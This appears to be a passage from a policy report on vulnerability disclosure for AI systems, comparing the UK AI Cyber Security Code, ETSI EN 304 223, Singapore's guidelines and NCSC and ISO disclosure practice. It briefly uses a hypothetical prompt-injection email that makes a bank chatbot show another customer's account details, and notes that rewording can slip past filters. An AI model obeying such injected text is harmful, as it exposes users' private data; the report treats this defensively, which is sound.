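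DSIT reports that respondents frequently suggested changes to "provision 6.4", which was the draft's number for the incident management plan. That plan is provision 6.5 in the final Code, where DSIT added a recovery plan and a duty to test and maintain both plans. Fewer than 15% of those who commented suggested changes to the disclosure provision, numbered 6.3 in the draft. Most respondents seem to have had no strong objection to it, or at least focused on other parts of the draft.

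Respondents were more divided on whether the Code gave organisations enough detail to improve security. Of 107 respondents, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% didn't know. DSIT called the 45% a majority, but it is a plurality. Even among those who said yes, the most common comment was a request for further provisions or guidance. DSIT decided against adding provisions to the Code because it "did not want to make it prescriptive", and commissioned the Implementation Guide instead.

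There are good reasons to keep provision 6.4 short. A large AI laboratory may receive many reports a week and a local council none, so a single deadline for replies would suit few organisations. A detailed list of AI flaws would also go out of date quickly. Organisations can find the details in existing disclosure standards, which the guide cites. DSIT followed the same reasoning throughout and removed every fixed time period from Principle 1, including the six-month limit between reviews of staff training material. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, wanted to go further, arguing that a code of practice should by definition contain principles or recommendations, not prescriptive requirements. That argument applies to the word "shall" as well as to extra detail.

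Those who wanted more detail had practical reasons. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body, considered the draft sensible, but its *Cybersecurity of AI* (2024) calls for more guidance on AI that directs physical systems. HackerOne's *Aligning Global Standards* lists "robust vulnerability disclosure processes" among the priorities in its submission, wording closer to the draft than to the final Code. HackerOne would profit from such a requirement, but its point is sound. A researcher deciding whether to test a chatbot needs to know whether the company permits it, and a policy can meet provision 6.4 without making that clear. Moving the details into the guide doesn't solve this, because the government allows organisations to meet the Code without following the guide.

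Of the 116 respondents who answered the question on DSIT's plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, 80% agreed and 11% disagreed. Some of those who disagreed wanted binding rules immediately, while others thought a new standard was unnecessary. According to techUK (2024), most members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code.

DSIT replied that support for its plan justified continuing with it, and that it wanted international agreement on baseline requirements first. It had also argued in the Call for Views that the government needed to understand the evidence more fully before regulating. Cost was another consideration, and 62% of 65 organisations expected the Code to affect them financially, although very few supplied figures. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised separate binding requirements, but only for the handful of companies developing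 the most powerful models.

A voluntary code depends largely on customers preferring suppliers that follow it. DSIT hoped that companies would compete on security, but its own research gives reason to doubt that they will. In a survey of 350 UK businesses that were using or considering AI, 39% had no specific security requirements for AI companies' products, and another 33% were unsure. Customers with no such requirements are unlikely to reject a supplier for lacking a disclosure policy. The survey covered only seven sectors, so the figures do not represent British business as a whole.

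The government has turned a voluntary code into law before. It published a code for internet-connected consumer devices in 2018 and later built on it in the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. techUK attributed the move to legislation to a lack of adherence to the voluntary code. DSIT said in 2024 that it intended to monitor the AI Code's uptake and effectiveness, and to keep working with interested parties to determine whether regulation was necessary.

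## Does turning the UK Code into a European standard make it binding?

The European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, doesn't bind companies. National standards bodies have to adopt the text in their own countries, but an AI developer can ignore it unless a contract or a law requires compliance. Neither the EU nor the UK seems to have required compliance by law so far.

### From the Code to EN 304 223

ETSI first published the content of the UK Code as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. A specification needs agreement only inside ETSI. Its committees generally work by consensus, and delegates represent their member organisations, not their countries (ETSI, 2025). A European Standard also has to pass a vote by national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN or the British Standards Institution.

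That procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the procedure gathered feedback from industry, governments and academia through the national bodies of over 30 European countries. In Slovenia, for example, the public could comment on ETSI's draft until 30 November. ETSI adopted the standard on the day the procedure closed, within eleven months of the Code's publication.

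Provision 5.2.2-4 in both ETSI documents has the same wording as the disclosure sentence in provision 6.4 of the Code. ETSI added nothing about what the disclosure policy should contain and left practical examples to a separate guide, TR 104 128.

ETSI's specification connects the Code's roles to those in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems. Under the specification, a Developer can be a "provider" in the Act's sense when it places a system on the market or puts it into service. A System Operator can be a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, and can also be a provider if it changes the system. The bank in the earlier example would be a deployer of its chatbot, and adapting the model might make it a provider too. ETSI's wording is looser than the Act's, under which a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system only in certain cases, such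 as after a substantial modification, so a company should check its legal role against the Act itself.

The upgrade to a European Standard also made a less visible change that affects disclosure. The specification, TS 104 223, listed 21 outside documents as "normative references", meaning they were necessary for applying the text. One was the 2023 Guidelines, cited at the start of the principle that contains the disclosure provision. Because the Guidelines say providers should let researchers look for flaws, someone could have argued that a policy under TS 104 223 had to permit such research.

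That argument no longer works, because ETSI moved all 21 documents in the European Standard to a list of background reading that is "not required for conformance". ETSI was probably only tidying the references, since the old list also included a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which other companies could hardly be required to follow. But a company can now conform to the one-sentence disclosure provision without reading anything else.

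More detailed requirements may follow for generative AI. When ETSI (2026) announced the European Standard, it promised a technical report applying the principles to these systems, with more prescriptive specifications "where necessary". The topics it named include deepfakes, misinformation and copyright, but not vulnerability disclosure.

### What national standards bodies have to do

ETSI required the national bodies to announce the standard by 31 March 2026. By 30 September 2026, they had to publish it as a national standard or endorse it, and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Some acted much sooner. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published its version a week later.

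The other two official European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, have a similar rule. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, a 2026 draft, says that members must make a finished European Standard a national standard "without any alteration". Their members include the national bodies of the UK, Switzerland and Türkiye, so the rule also applies outside the EU.

A national standards body must withdraw its own AI security standard if any requirement in it contradicts EN 304 223, even if the body's members prefer their own standard. This duty is meant to give a company that sells in many countries one text to follow. It covers only standards, so a government could still pass a stricter law on disclosure. It also doesn't cover the UK Code, because a government department published it, not the national standards body.

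Adoption does not oblige companies to follow the standard. An Estonian firm with no disclosure policy doesn't break the law merely by failing to follow Estonia's version of EN 304 223. As with the Code, the requirements apply only to firms that claim to conform.

In *A world first*, ETSI writes that European Standard status means "wider adoption, stronger credibility, and alignment with European legislation". The first two are plausible claims about influence. The third could be misread to mean that following the standard satisfies the law, which is not the case for the AI Act.

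### How a voluntary standard gains force

The most direct way to make the standard binding is through a contract. ETSI kept the Code's provision on checking suppliers, and the bank could follow it by writing EN 304 223 into its agreement with the AI company. The company would then breach the contract if it had no disclosure policy. But normally only the bank could enforce the term. A researcher whose report the company ignored would have no claim under the contract and might not know it existed.

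Public bodies can achieve something similar by accepting bids only from suppliers that conform to the standard. Auditors or insurers could also use it as a checklist. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* says the standard "is not itself a requirement" but predicts that it will influence audits, procurement and regulators' expectations. HackerOne has a commercial interest in that outcome, but buyers often use standards this way because citing a published text is easier than writing their own security terms.

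This route depends on customers asking, and DSIT's survey suggests many don't. But DSIT wants to raise awareness of EN 304 223 and broaden its adoption across industry, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

A standard gains most force when a law refers to it. In the EU, this usually happens through harmonised standards.

### Why EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act

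The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of cyber security, but it does not set out the technical details. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards translate such legal requirements into technical specifications. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". Following the standard is optional, but a provider that chooses another method must itself show that the method meets those requirements.

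A standards organisation cannot create a harmonised standard on its own initiative. ETSI's AI Act analysis explains that the EU must specifically request the standard and cite it in its Official Journal. Mueck (2026), in *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data*, adds that the presumption of conformity begins only with that citation. Mueck, who chairs ETSI's board, distinguishes harmonised standards from documents that ETSI writes for global use, and gives EN 304 223 as an example of the latter.

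ETSI did not receive the request for the AI Act. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for the standard, reported in *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (2025) that ETSI had "not been invited to address" it. The Estonian catalogue entry for EN 304 223 is consistent with this, since it lists "None" under related directives or regulations.

The work went to CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee is writing a separate standard, prEN 18282, to support the Act's cyber security requirements. CEN-CENELEC sent the draft out for comment in May 2026, and the catalogue lists publication as planned for January 2027. Even then, the standard would have to be cited in the Official Journal before anyone could rely on the presumption of conformity.

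The two standards also differ in content. ETSI's is a baseline for AI systems in general and includes staff training, supplier checks and disclosure. CEN-CENELEC's draft is mainly for high-risk systems and concentrates on attacks specific to AI, leaving conventional cyber security to other standards. For example, it has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning attacks.

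None of the headings in the CEN-CENELEC draft concerns disclosure policies or reports from outsiders. The closest is a clause on identifying vulnerabilities, which a provider could presumably satisfy with its own tests. If the final text does not require providers to publish a disclosure policy, a provider could gain the presumption of conformity on cyber security without giving researchers anywhere to send a report. A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers disclosure for many digital products.

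EN 304 223 may still help a company prepare for the AI Act. Cadzow told the same workshop that the earlier specification "maps to most of the requirements" in the Act, and ETSI lists experts from the CEN-CENELEC committee among the European Standard's contributors. A company that has documented its training data and tested its model would have less left to do. But an overlap in subjects does not give a company the legal presumption, and a regulator could still find its measures inadequate.

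### How an assessor would check for a disclosure policy

ETSI plans to supply verification methods in another specification, TS 104 216, on conformance assessment, which it does not appear to have published yet. In the introduction to EN 304 223, ETSI writes in the present tense that TS 104 216 "provides guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems", but techUK described it as still in development after EN 304 223 came out. ETSI's committee page, *TC SAI*, did not include it among four featured documents in July 2026, though such a short list is weak evidence.

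The delay isn't unusual. ETSI's equivalent document for consumer connected devices, TS 103 701, came out in August 2021, fourteen months after the European Standard that devices are tested against. It also gives an idea of what to expect on disclosure, where the tester checks that the manufacturer's policy is publicly available and contains the details the standard requires.

An assessor of an AI company would have less guidance, only that the policy must be clear, accessible, published and implemented. Publication is easy to check. To judge accessibility, the assessor might check that someone who isn't a customer can read the policy and send a report. Clarity is more subjective, although a policy that gives no address for reports would presumably fail.

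"Implement" is the most important word to test and the hardest. An assessor could ask for records of past vulnerability reports, but a small company may never have received one. The assessor could instead send a trial report and see whether anyone replies, but the provision has no deadline, so the assessor would have to decide whether a reply after six weeks counts as a working policy. Two assessors could reach different answers about the same company unless ETSI settles the question in TS 104 216.

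ETSI could not settle everything in the assessment method, because an assessment method is supposed to test a standard's requirements, not add to them. An assessor would therefore struggle to fail a policy that forbids all testing, and changing that would probably require a new version of EN 304 223.

The standard also has no scoring system that would let a company make up for a missing disclosure policy with, for example, excellent access controls. Some of the 72 "trackable principles" that Mueck counts in the text are only recommendations, but a company without a disclosure policy does not conform.

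### The precedent of connected devices

The UK's earlier code for consumer connected devices, such as cameras, toys and smart speakers, did lead to a legal duty on disclosure.

| Stage | Connected devices | AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK code of practice | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| ETSI technical specification | February 2019 (TS 103 645) | April 2025 (TS 104 223) |
| European Standard | June 2020 (EN 303 645) | December 2025 (EN 304 223) |
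| UK Act of Parliament | December 2022 | None |
| Legal duties take effect | April 2024 | None |

The second of the 2018 code's 13 guidelines was that companies should provide a public contact point as part of a vulnerability disclosure policy. ETSI made this more specific in EN 303 645, where provision 5.2-1 requires the manufacturer's policy to include contact information and timelines for acknowledging a report and for giving status updates until the issue is resolved. EN 304 223 does not set minimum contents like these for a disclosure policy.

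The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 then gave ministers the power to set security requirements for these devices. They used it to turn only three of the 13 guidelines into law. One bans universal default passwords, and another requires manufacturers to state how long they will provide security updates. The third requires them to publish how to report a security issue, and when the person reporting it can expect an acknowledgement and status updates. This information must be in English and free of charge, and the manufacturer cannot demand personal details before showing it.

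The ministers also allowed manufacturers to satisfy the reporting duty by meeting provision 5.2-1 of EN 303 645, so a European Standard that began as voluntary became a recognised way to comply with the law. A company that fails to comply with the law can face a penalty of up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The legal duty is still modest, because manufacturers choose their own response times and don't have to permit testing or promise researchers a safe harbour. But a researcher who finds a flaw in a baby monitor should now be able to learn where to report it and when to expect an answer.

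The law already applies to some AI. The reporting duty covers a device's software as well as its hardware, so the maker of a smart speaker probably has to accept reports about the speaker's voice assistant. A chatbot used through a website is not a connected device, so its developer has no equivalent duty under this law. The same language model could therefore be used in both products, but only the speaker's maker would have to publish a contact for reporting flaws.

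### How far AI is likely to follow

AI security went from a UK code to a European Standard in about eleven months, compared with twenty for connected devices. The later stages took longer for devices, and the whole process, from the code to a legal duty in force, took five and a half years. At that pace, a legal duty on AI developers would begin in mid-2030.

If any part of the AI Code becomes law, disclosure may well be among the first. It was one of only three device guidelines that ministers chose to make law. Publishing a contact and response times costs little, and a regulator can check for them from outside the company. Low uptake of the AI Code could also prompt a law, as techUK believes low uptake of the device code did.

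But AI would be harder to legislate for. The device law applies to physical products, and it also places duties on importers and retailers, which helps when the manufacturer is abroad. A foreign company can offer a chatbot to people in the UK without an importer or retailer. The AI Code also covers far more organisations, including councils and small shops that run chatbots. Ministers would have to decide whether all of them need a disclosure policy or only the companies that develop models. They would also have to specify what a policy must contain at minimum, because EN 304 223 does not.

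A revision of the Code is closer than a law, but it may not change much about disclosure. After the European Standard came out, techUK reported that the UK would "soon" update the Code to align with it, but no revised version seems to have followed yet. ETSI left the disclosure sentence unchanged, so alignment alone would give the government no reason to alter provision 6.4.

The government's most recent legislative step is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled on 19 October 2026. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents occur and stop them from happening again. Disclosure can work earlier, since a researcher may report a flaw before anyone has exploited it. After the amendment, the government plans secondary legislation and a consultation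 with industry. It could use these to propose a duty to publish a contact for vulnerability reports, though the amendment's stated purpose does not include this.

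## What does Singapore ask of organisations that run AI systems?

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore asks organisations that run AI systems to give users a way to report problems, and asks for little else on disclosure. This advice is in guideline 4.4 of its 2024 Guidelines, "Establish a vulnerability disclosure process", which is two sentences long. The first explains that AI's adaptive nature can make attacks and unintended behaviour hard to detect, even when an organisation monitors its system. The second says there should be "a feedback process for users to share any findings of concern", because those findings might reveal vulnerabilities.

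In guideline 4.1, the agency describes AI systems as "dynamic and adaptive to input". In that sense, the reason applies even to the many chatbots that don't keep learning from their users and whose weights stay the same until the developer releases a new version. A language model accepts any text, so nobody can list every attack in advance, and a monitor that looks only for known attacks will miss new ones.

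Users can notice things a monitor misses. Customers ask a bank's chatbot about their accounts all day, so an answer containing a balance looks normal in the logs, but a customer who sees a stranger's balance knows something is wrong. Ordinary users wouldn't notice a problem they can't see, such as a model extraction attack that copies the bank's model. A specialist would probably have to look for that weakness.

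### What guideline 4.4 leaves out

Guideline 4.4 covers less of the disclosure process than its heading suggests, because it stops once the report has arrived. It doesn't mention replying to the user, fixing the flaw, warning anyone else or publishing the flaw, which is normally the last step of disclosure. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore also sets no deadline and names no authority to notify, although its own response team, SingCERT, accepts vulnerability reports.

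The agency asks for a "process" but not for a published policy. DSIT used the same word in its draft Code, but also wanted organisations to publish their process. A "report a problem" button in a bank's app would probably satisfy guideline 4.4, but would not be enough on its own to meet the UK Code.

The Singapore agency also leaves out security researchers. It had signed the 2023 Guidelines, which ask providers to let researchers look for flaws, but eleven months later it mentioned only "users", a word its glossary doesn't define. A researcher who opens an account with the bank is a user in the ordinary sense, but one who isn't a customer may find that the reporting form requires a login. Even a researcher with an account can't tell from a feedback form whether the bank permits testing.

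There is some evidence that inviting outsiders to report flaws is worthwhile. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, cites studies in which third-party disclosure improved security in various industries and led companies to patch much faster. The patching study dates from 2010, so the effect may be smaller for flaws in models, which developers often can't patch. The US government already requires its civilian agencies and federal IT contractors to adopt disclosure policies, according to the same paper.

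The Guidelines from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore cover only cyber security risks to AI systems. They exclude AI safety, fairness, transparency and inclusion, as well as the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, disinformation and scams. The agency accepts that some of its recommended actions may overlap with these excluded subjects.

Users are unlikely to sort their findings this way. Suppose a customer notices that the chatbot describes loans less favourably to people with foreign names. This is a fairness problem, outside the scope of the Guidelines, but the customer would reasonably call it a "finding of concern" and report it through the same form. Staff reading the reports would need to know which colleagues handle such complaints. The agency's phrase "unintended behaviour" makes the boundary even less clear, since it could include some safety failures.

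### Organisations that did not build the model

In *Securing AI systems*, a talk to security professionals in Singapore, Loh (2025) said the NCSC and CISA text was aimed at AI service providers and developers, while the Singapore agency wrote for system owners. Loh is the agency's lead consultant for AI security, so this account may reflect the agency's intention to reach the many organisations that only buy AI.

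That choice of reader may explain why guideline 4.4 doesn't mention security advisories. A bank that runs a chatbot on its own website can change it for every customer at once, and the customers have nothing to install. The explanation is weaker for system owners that develop their own models, who are also covered by the Guidelines. Such an owner can fix its model and might supply it to other companies, but guideline 4.4 recommends only the same feedback process.

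Speaking after Loh at the same event, Wong Onn Chee warned that users of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, are "at the mercy of the LLM service vendor" when a vulnerability comes through the supply chain. Wong co-leads the Singapore chapter of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore deals with this dependence mainly in guideline 2.1. It advises system owners to make sure that suppliers follow security policies and internationally recognised standards, or to manage the risk another way. The agency also suggests checking components against vulnerability databases. This check finds only published flaws, so it would not alert a bank to a weakness that the AI company had not disclosed.

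A bank could go further under guideline 2.1 by asking each AI company, before signing a contract, how it accepts reports from business customers, how quickly it replies and whether it conforms to EN 304 223.

### A flaw the bank cannot fix

Suppose a customer of the bank in the earlier example uses a form in its app to report the email that makes the chatbot show another person's account details.

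The bank first has to confirm the report. This may take several attempts because, as Loh pointed out, AI results can be hard to replicate. The bank needs the exact text the customer used and, ideally, a record of the session.

In guideline 4.1, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore says that system owners "may wish to" log prompts and other inputs themselves, because outside providers may leave them unlogged for privacy reasons. The wording is weak, but the advice is valuable here because the bank may not be able to rely on the audit logs that the 2023 Guidelines ask providers to supply.

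Next, the bank has to limit the harm without changing the model. Loh used a similar example, a chatbot that looks up documents to answer questions and runs on a model its owner rents from a cloud provider. The owner gives the model instructions that set boundaries for its answers, and filters out prompt injection attacks at a gateway that messages pass through. A manager also regularly reviews the logs for strange answers, in case an attack has got past the other defences.

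The bank could probably add the malicious email to a filter like this within hours. That would stop exact copies, but an attacker could reword the email. Keeping account data away from sessions that read outside text would be safer, though customers would lose a useful feature in the meantime.

To get the model itself changed, the bank has to tell the AI company about the weakness, but the Guidelines don't specifically ask it to. Guideline 3.2 comes closest: system owners should have incident response, escalation and remediation plans. The bank could include the AI company in its escalation plan. Here the customer saw somebody else's details, so there has clearly been an incident. If the customer had spotted the weakness before any data leaked, the bank might not have considered it an incident.

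Before reporting the flaw to the AI company, the bank would also have to remove customers' personal data from the logs that prove it, or recreate the attack with invented accounts. Even then, the Guidelines don't require the AI company to respond, because they don't address it as a supplier. The bank has to rely on its contract or on the AI company's wish to keep it as a customer.

If the AI company does release an improved model, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore says in guideline 4.3 that owners should manage the risks of model updates. The bank should therefore try the email on the new version several times and check that the chatbot still answers ordinary questions correctly.

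If the AI company can't fix the model, the bank reaches the last step of the agency's risk assessment, where the owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or do more about it. The bank could permanently block the chatbot from account data, or switch to another model, which may well have a similar weakness.

The AI company's other customers may still be exposed. An insurer that uses the same model could be vulnerable to the same email, but the bank has no list of the model's other users. According to *FLARE-AI*, coordination between several parties is particularly difficult when one flaw affects several AI systems. The AI company is best placed to warn its customers because it knows who they are, but it must first hear about the flaw. The bank can meet guideline 4.4 by accepting the customer's report and protecting its own chatbot, without telling anybody else.

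### The Companion Guide

The agency left practical measures to the Companion Guide. Loh explained that the Guidelines contain 14 principles that the agency hopes will stay valid as the technology changes, while the Guide has 51 controls for decision-makers, developers and security teams. The controls follow the Guidelines' numbering, so control 4.1.1, on monitoring inputs for suspicious activity, belongs to guideline 4.1.

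An organisation first assesses its risks and decides which matter most, then uses the Guide to choose controls. Loh said the organisation could use its existing risk management methods for all the other steps. Loh's sample checklist lets the owner mark each control "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and describe how it applied the control to its system.

The sample contains five controls for the rented-model chatbot: trusted sources, protecting the model against attack, testing before release, monitoring inputs and human review of outputs. None comes under guideline 4.4. A short example in a talk can't include all 51 controls, but an owner that copied the sample would rely on its own tests and monitoring, and guideline 4.4 exists because monitoring can miss things.

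The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore developed the Companion Guide with AI and security practitioners. None of its controls are mandatory, so a system owner can follow the Guidelines without adopting any particular control. This suits organisations as different as a bank and a small shop. But a company that says it follows the Companion Guide may have marked the controls a customer cares about as not applicable, so the customer learns little from that claim.

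The agency promised to update both documents as "living resources" and invites suggestions by email. It could revise them much faster than ETSI can revise a European Standard, but it doesn't seem to have revised either yet. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted CSA companion guide on securing AI systems* lists only one event, the Guide's adoption on 15 October 2024. In June 2026 the agency was still directing readers to the October 2024 texts.

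### The 2024 consultation

The agency consulted on drafts of both documents from 31 July to 15 September 2024, and published the final versions a month later. It received 28 submissions from AI and technology companies, cyber security firms and professional associations, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). The agency said the feedback made its advice clearer and brought it closer to international standards, but did not mention any comments on disclosure.

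The disclosure item was already in the draft put out for consultation, though the consultation may have changed its wording. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024), a law firm's summary written during the consultation, lists vulnerability disclosure processes among the recommendations for the operations and maintenance stage. The agency's description of the respondents does not mention consumer groups, which might have represented the users whom guideline 4.4 relies on to report problems.

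### The addendum on AI agents

Since 2024 the agency has supplemented the Guidelines with a separate document on AI agents. It released a draft for comment in October 2025 (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI*, 2025). The consultation ran until the end of December, and the final version followed in June 2026. The agency tells system owners to read the new document alongside the two earlier ones (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *Securing Agentic AI*, 2026).

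The addendum explains how the owner can find risks by mapping the steps of an agent's work and looking for points where an attacker could exploit a weakness. It also provides controls and worked examples, including coding assistants, fraud detection and automated checks on a company's new clients. The agency mentions no change to guideline 4.4 in either announcement, so the feedback process for users seems to remain its basic advice on disclosure, including for agents.

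The mapping could still help an owner respond to a vulnerability report. Suppose someone reports that a forged document can trick the bank's agent into approving a new client. With the mapping, the bank can see which step reads the document and what the agent can do afterwards, and it can require a person to approve that step until it has a better solution.

Guideline 4.4's focus on users fits agents less well. The users of a bank's fraud detection agent are the bank's staff. A customer whose payment the agent wrongly blocks may not know the agent exists, but could be the first to notice a problem. The bank would need to accept reports from people affected by the agent as well as from those who operate it.

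The agency took a broader view in a discussion paper, also called *Securing Agentic AI*, with FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research organisation. The paper treats security as a responsibility shared by developers, vendors, businesses, users, regulators and researchers. Guideline 4.4 involves only the business that runs the system and the system's users. For the bank, the most useful addition would be an instruction to pass reports on to the model's developer and a requirement that the developer respond.

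## What should an AI developer's disclosure policy contain?

None of the four main texts sets out what a disclosure policy should contain. A company has to look in supporting guidance, much of which predates the AI texts and deals with ordinary software.

### The official examples

The UK government's Implementation Guide advises organisations to explain how to report a vulnerability and to include "timelines for acknowledgment and resolution". It then applies provision 6.4 to four imaginary organisations.

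An organisation that builds a chatbot on someone else's model, like the bank in the earlier example, writes its policy with a free NCSC toolkit. A software company that retrains an open model to detect fraud and a company that sells access to its own large language model both follow the international standard ISO/IEC 29147. A small organisation that releases its model openly puts a policy on its website, with a contact email for AI vulnerabilities and a promise to respond within 48 hours. ETSI's *TR 104 128* (2025), the guide to the ETSI version of the Code, keeps all four cases almost word for word.

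The UK government recommends a resolution timeline, but the template policy in the NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* has no deadline for a fix. The NCSC also tells organisations in the toolkit that they don't need to "commit to timescales" when they explain their plans to a finder. The bank could therefore copy the template and still lack the recommended timeline.

The smallest organisation also has the shortest deadline for a first reply, at 48 hours compared with five working days in the NCSC's template. Taken literally, 48 hours means a report sent on Friday evening needs an answer by Sunday evening. A small developer might do better to promise a reply within two working days and keep to it.

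Resolution times are harder to set for models. Elsewhere in the guide, the UK government suggests that the chatbot's developer patch critical flaws in third-party components within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and minor ones within 30 days. Those periods are realistic when somebody else has already written the patch. A developer that must retrain a model, and may find that retraining doesn't help, could instead promise to provide, by a certain date, either a fix or advice on limiting the harm.

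### The parts of a policy

The NCSC describes five things that a basic policy should contain, and its template adds a few more. The contents list of ISO/IEC 29147, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018), sorts policy elements into required, recommended and optional.

| Element | NCSC Toolkit | ISO/IEC 29147 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact route | In the basic policy | Required |
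| Secure communication | In the basic policy | Recommended |
| What to put in a report | In the basic policy | Recommended |
| What the finder can expect | In the basic policy | Recommended |
| Scope | In the basic policy | Recommended |
| Publication | In the template | Recommended |
| Credit for the finder | Suggested, but not in the template | Recommended |
| Legal position | In the template | Optional |
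| Timeline for disclosure | None | Optional |

The only element ISO requires in a policy is a contact method, so a page with just an email address would be enough. However, the standard also covers receiving reports, publishing advisories and coordinating with other companies, so the fraud-detection firm takes on more work than the table shows. It also has to buy the standard from ISO for 179 Swiss francs.

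The NCSC recommends receiving reports through a dedicated email address or, better, a secure web form. The form should accept anonymous reports and give each one a reference number. To help finders locate the contact route, the organisation can publish a small text file called security.txt in a standard place on its website. The file gives the contact route, a link to the policy and an expiry date, and can also link to a key for encrypting messages. *Advocating security.txt across UK government* (2023) recommends an expiry date less than a year ahead, so that nobody relies on outdated details. This also means someone at the organisation has to check the file every year.

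A security.txt file only helps people who visit the developer's own website. Many people download open models from another company's hosting site, where the developer can't add this file, so the developer should repeat the contact address in the model's documentation there.

The NCSC's sample report form has three mandatory fields: the affected product or address, a description of the flaw, and the steps to reproduce it. For a model, the steps need to include the model's version, the exact prompt, the settings and how many attempts succeeded. Without those details, the developer may test a different version or give up after one failed attempt.

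A policy's scope covers the systems people may test and the methods they may use. The NCSC's template forbids, among other things, changing data, overwhelming a service with requests and accessing "unnecessary, excessive or significant amounts of data". That last limit is awkward for a researcher who wants to show how much training data a model has memorised. The developer could ask the researcher to stop at the first convincing example, then measure the extent of the memorisation itself by comparing the model's outputs with its training data. The policy should also make clear whether people can report jailbreaks to the same address as vulnerabilities.

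An organisation that uses the template promises to respond to a report within five working days and aims to triage it within ten. Finders may ask about progress, but no more than once every 14 days.

The template's terms on publication suit AI models poorly. Until the organisation has resolved the flaw, the finder may share details only through the channels in security.txt. After that, the organisation welcomes requests to publish. If the flaw has no fix, the finder may never be allowed to publish. Read literally, the terms would also stop a finder from warning a second company whose product has the same weakness. An AI developer should add a date after which the finder may publish even without a fix, and allow private reports to other affected companies.

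The NCSC suggests crediting finders in a public list or with a letter of thanks, and advises organisations to check first that each finder wants to be named.

### After the report arrives

A disclosure policy is for outsiders. ISO covers how a company handles vulnerabilities internally in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, which ISO (2019) requires companies to use together with ISO/IEC 29147. Under ISO/IEC 30111, a company "shall" have a separate policy for its own staff. That policy should list who is responsible at each stage, guard against early leaks and set a target schedule for fixes. ISO also wants senior managers to provide the necessary resources and someone to have the authority to make decisions about vulnerabilities.

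The stages of the process are preparation, receipt, verification, developing a fix, releasing it and follow-up after release. Argus' *ISO/IEC 30111:2013*, a security company's summary of the previous edition, describes verification as an initial investigation, a search for the root cause and a decision on priority. It also lists reasons for closing a report at this stage, for example that staff can't reproduce the flaw or that it belongs to a third party.

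Both reasons should be applied carefully to AI. One failed attempt to reproduce a flaw in a model is weak evidence that the flaw doesn't exist. If the bank closes a report because the flaw is in the AI company's model, the chatbot stays vulnerable. The NCSC tells organisations to discuss such reports with the third party. According to the Slovenian edition of the standard, SIST (2020), a company's response team should also track flaws in components from outside suppliers and arrange to share reports with other companies where appropriate.

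The same team should publish the vulnerability when the fix is released, so that users can act on the disclosure. If the developer can't fully repair a model, it could publish once it has a filter or a safer configuration to offer, because ISO (2020) defines remediation as a change that removes or mitigates a vulnerability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise advises emphasising mitigations over patches when disclosing machine-learning flaws.

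ISO is preparing a new edition of ISO/IEC 30111. The working draft's title now includes disclosure as well as handling, so the new edition may cover more of the process in one document.

### Consent, safe harbour and the law

The 2023 Guidelines from the NCSC and its partners ask providers to give researchers consent to look for flaws. The NCSC's own template does not expressly give that consent. It lists what researchers must not do without saying that anything else is allowed, and its legal clause denies permission for anything "inconsistent with the law". A researcher could argue that the list of prohibitions implies consent to everything else, but few would want to rely on that in court.

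To follow the Guidelines, a company should add a sentence that authorises testing within the policy's limits. It can also add a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action over that testing. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, unauthorised access to a computer is an offence, but access is authorised if a person entitled to control it has consented. Clear consent can therefore mean that there is no offence, while a safe harbour only makes a complaint less likely.

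Singapore's Computer Misuse Act has a nearly identical test of consent, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also depends on whether access was authorised.

British public bodies differ in how far they go beyond the NCSC's template to protect researchers from legal action. FCDO Services, the Foreign Office's technology provider, promises in *Vulnerability reporting* not to seek prosecution of researchers who act in good faith and follow its policy. That is a strong promise, though it doesn't mention civil claims. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *Vulnerability Reporting Service* offers less. If a third party takes legal action, the centre "can take steps" to make it known that the researcher followed the policy.

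A company can't consent on behalf of another firm whose servers it uses, or excuse a researcher from data-protection law if the model reveals personal details. Its promise also doesn't bind prosecutors. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that policy doesn't bind the states or prevent private lawsuits. Singapore's Act doesn't appear to contain a general defence for such research, so written consent is especially important there.

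Open models avoid part of this problem. A researcher who downloads one and attacks it on their own computer doesn't access anyone else's system, so computer-misuse law is unlikely to apply. The model's licence might still prohibit the test, so the developer's promise should cover claims under the licence too.

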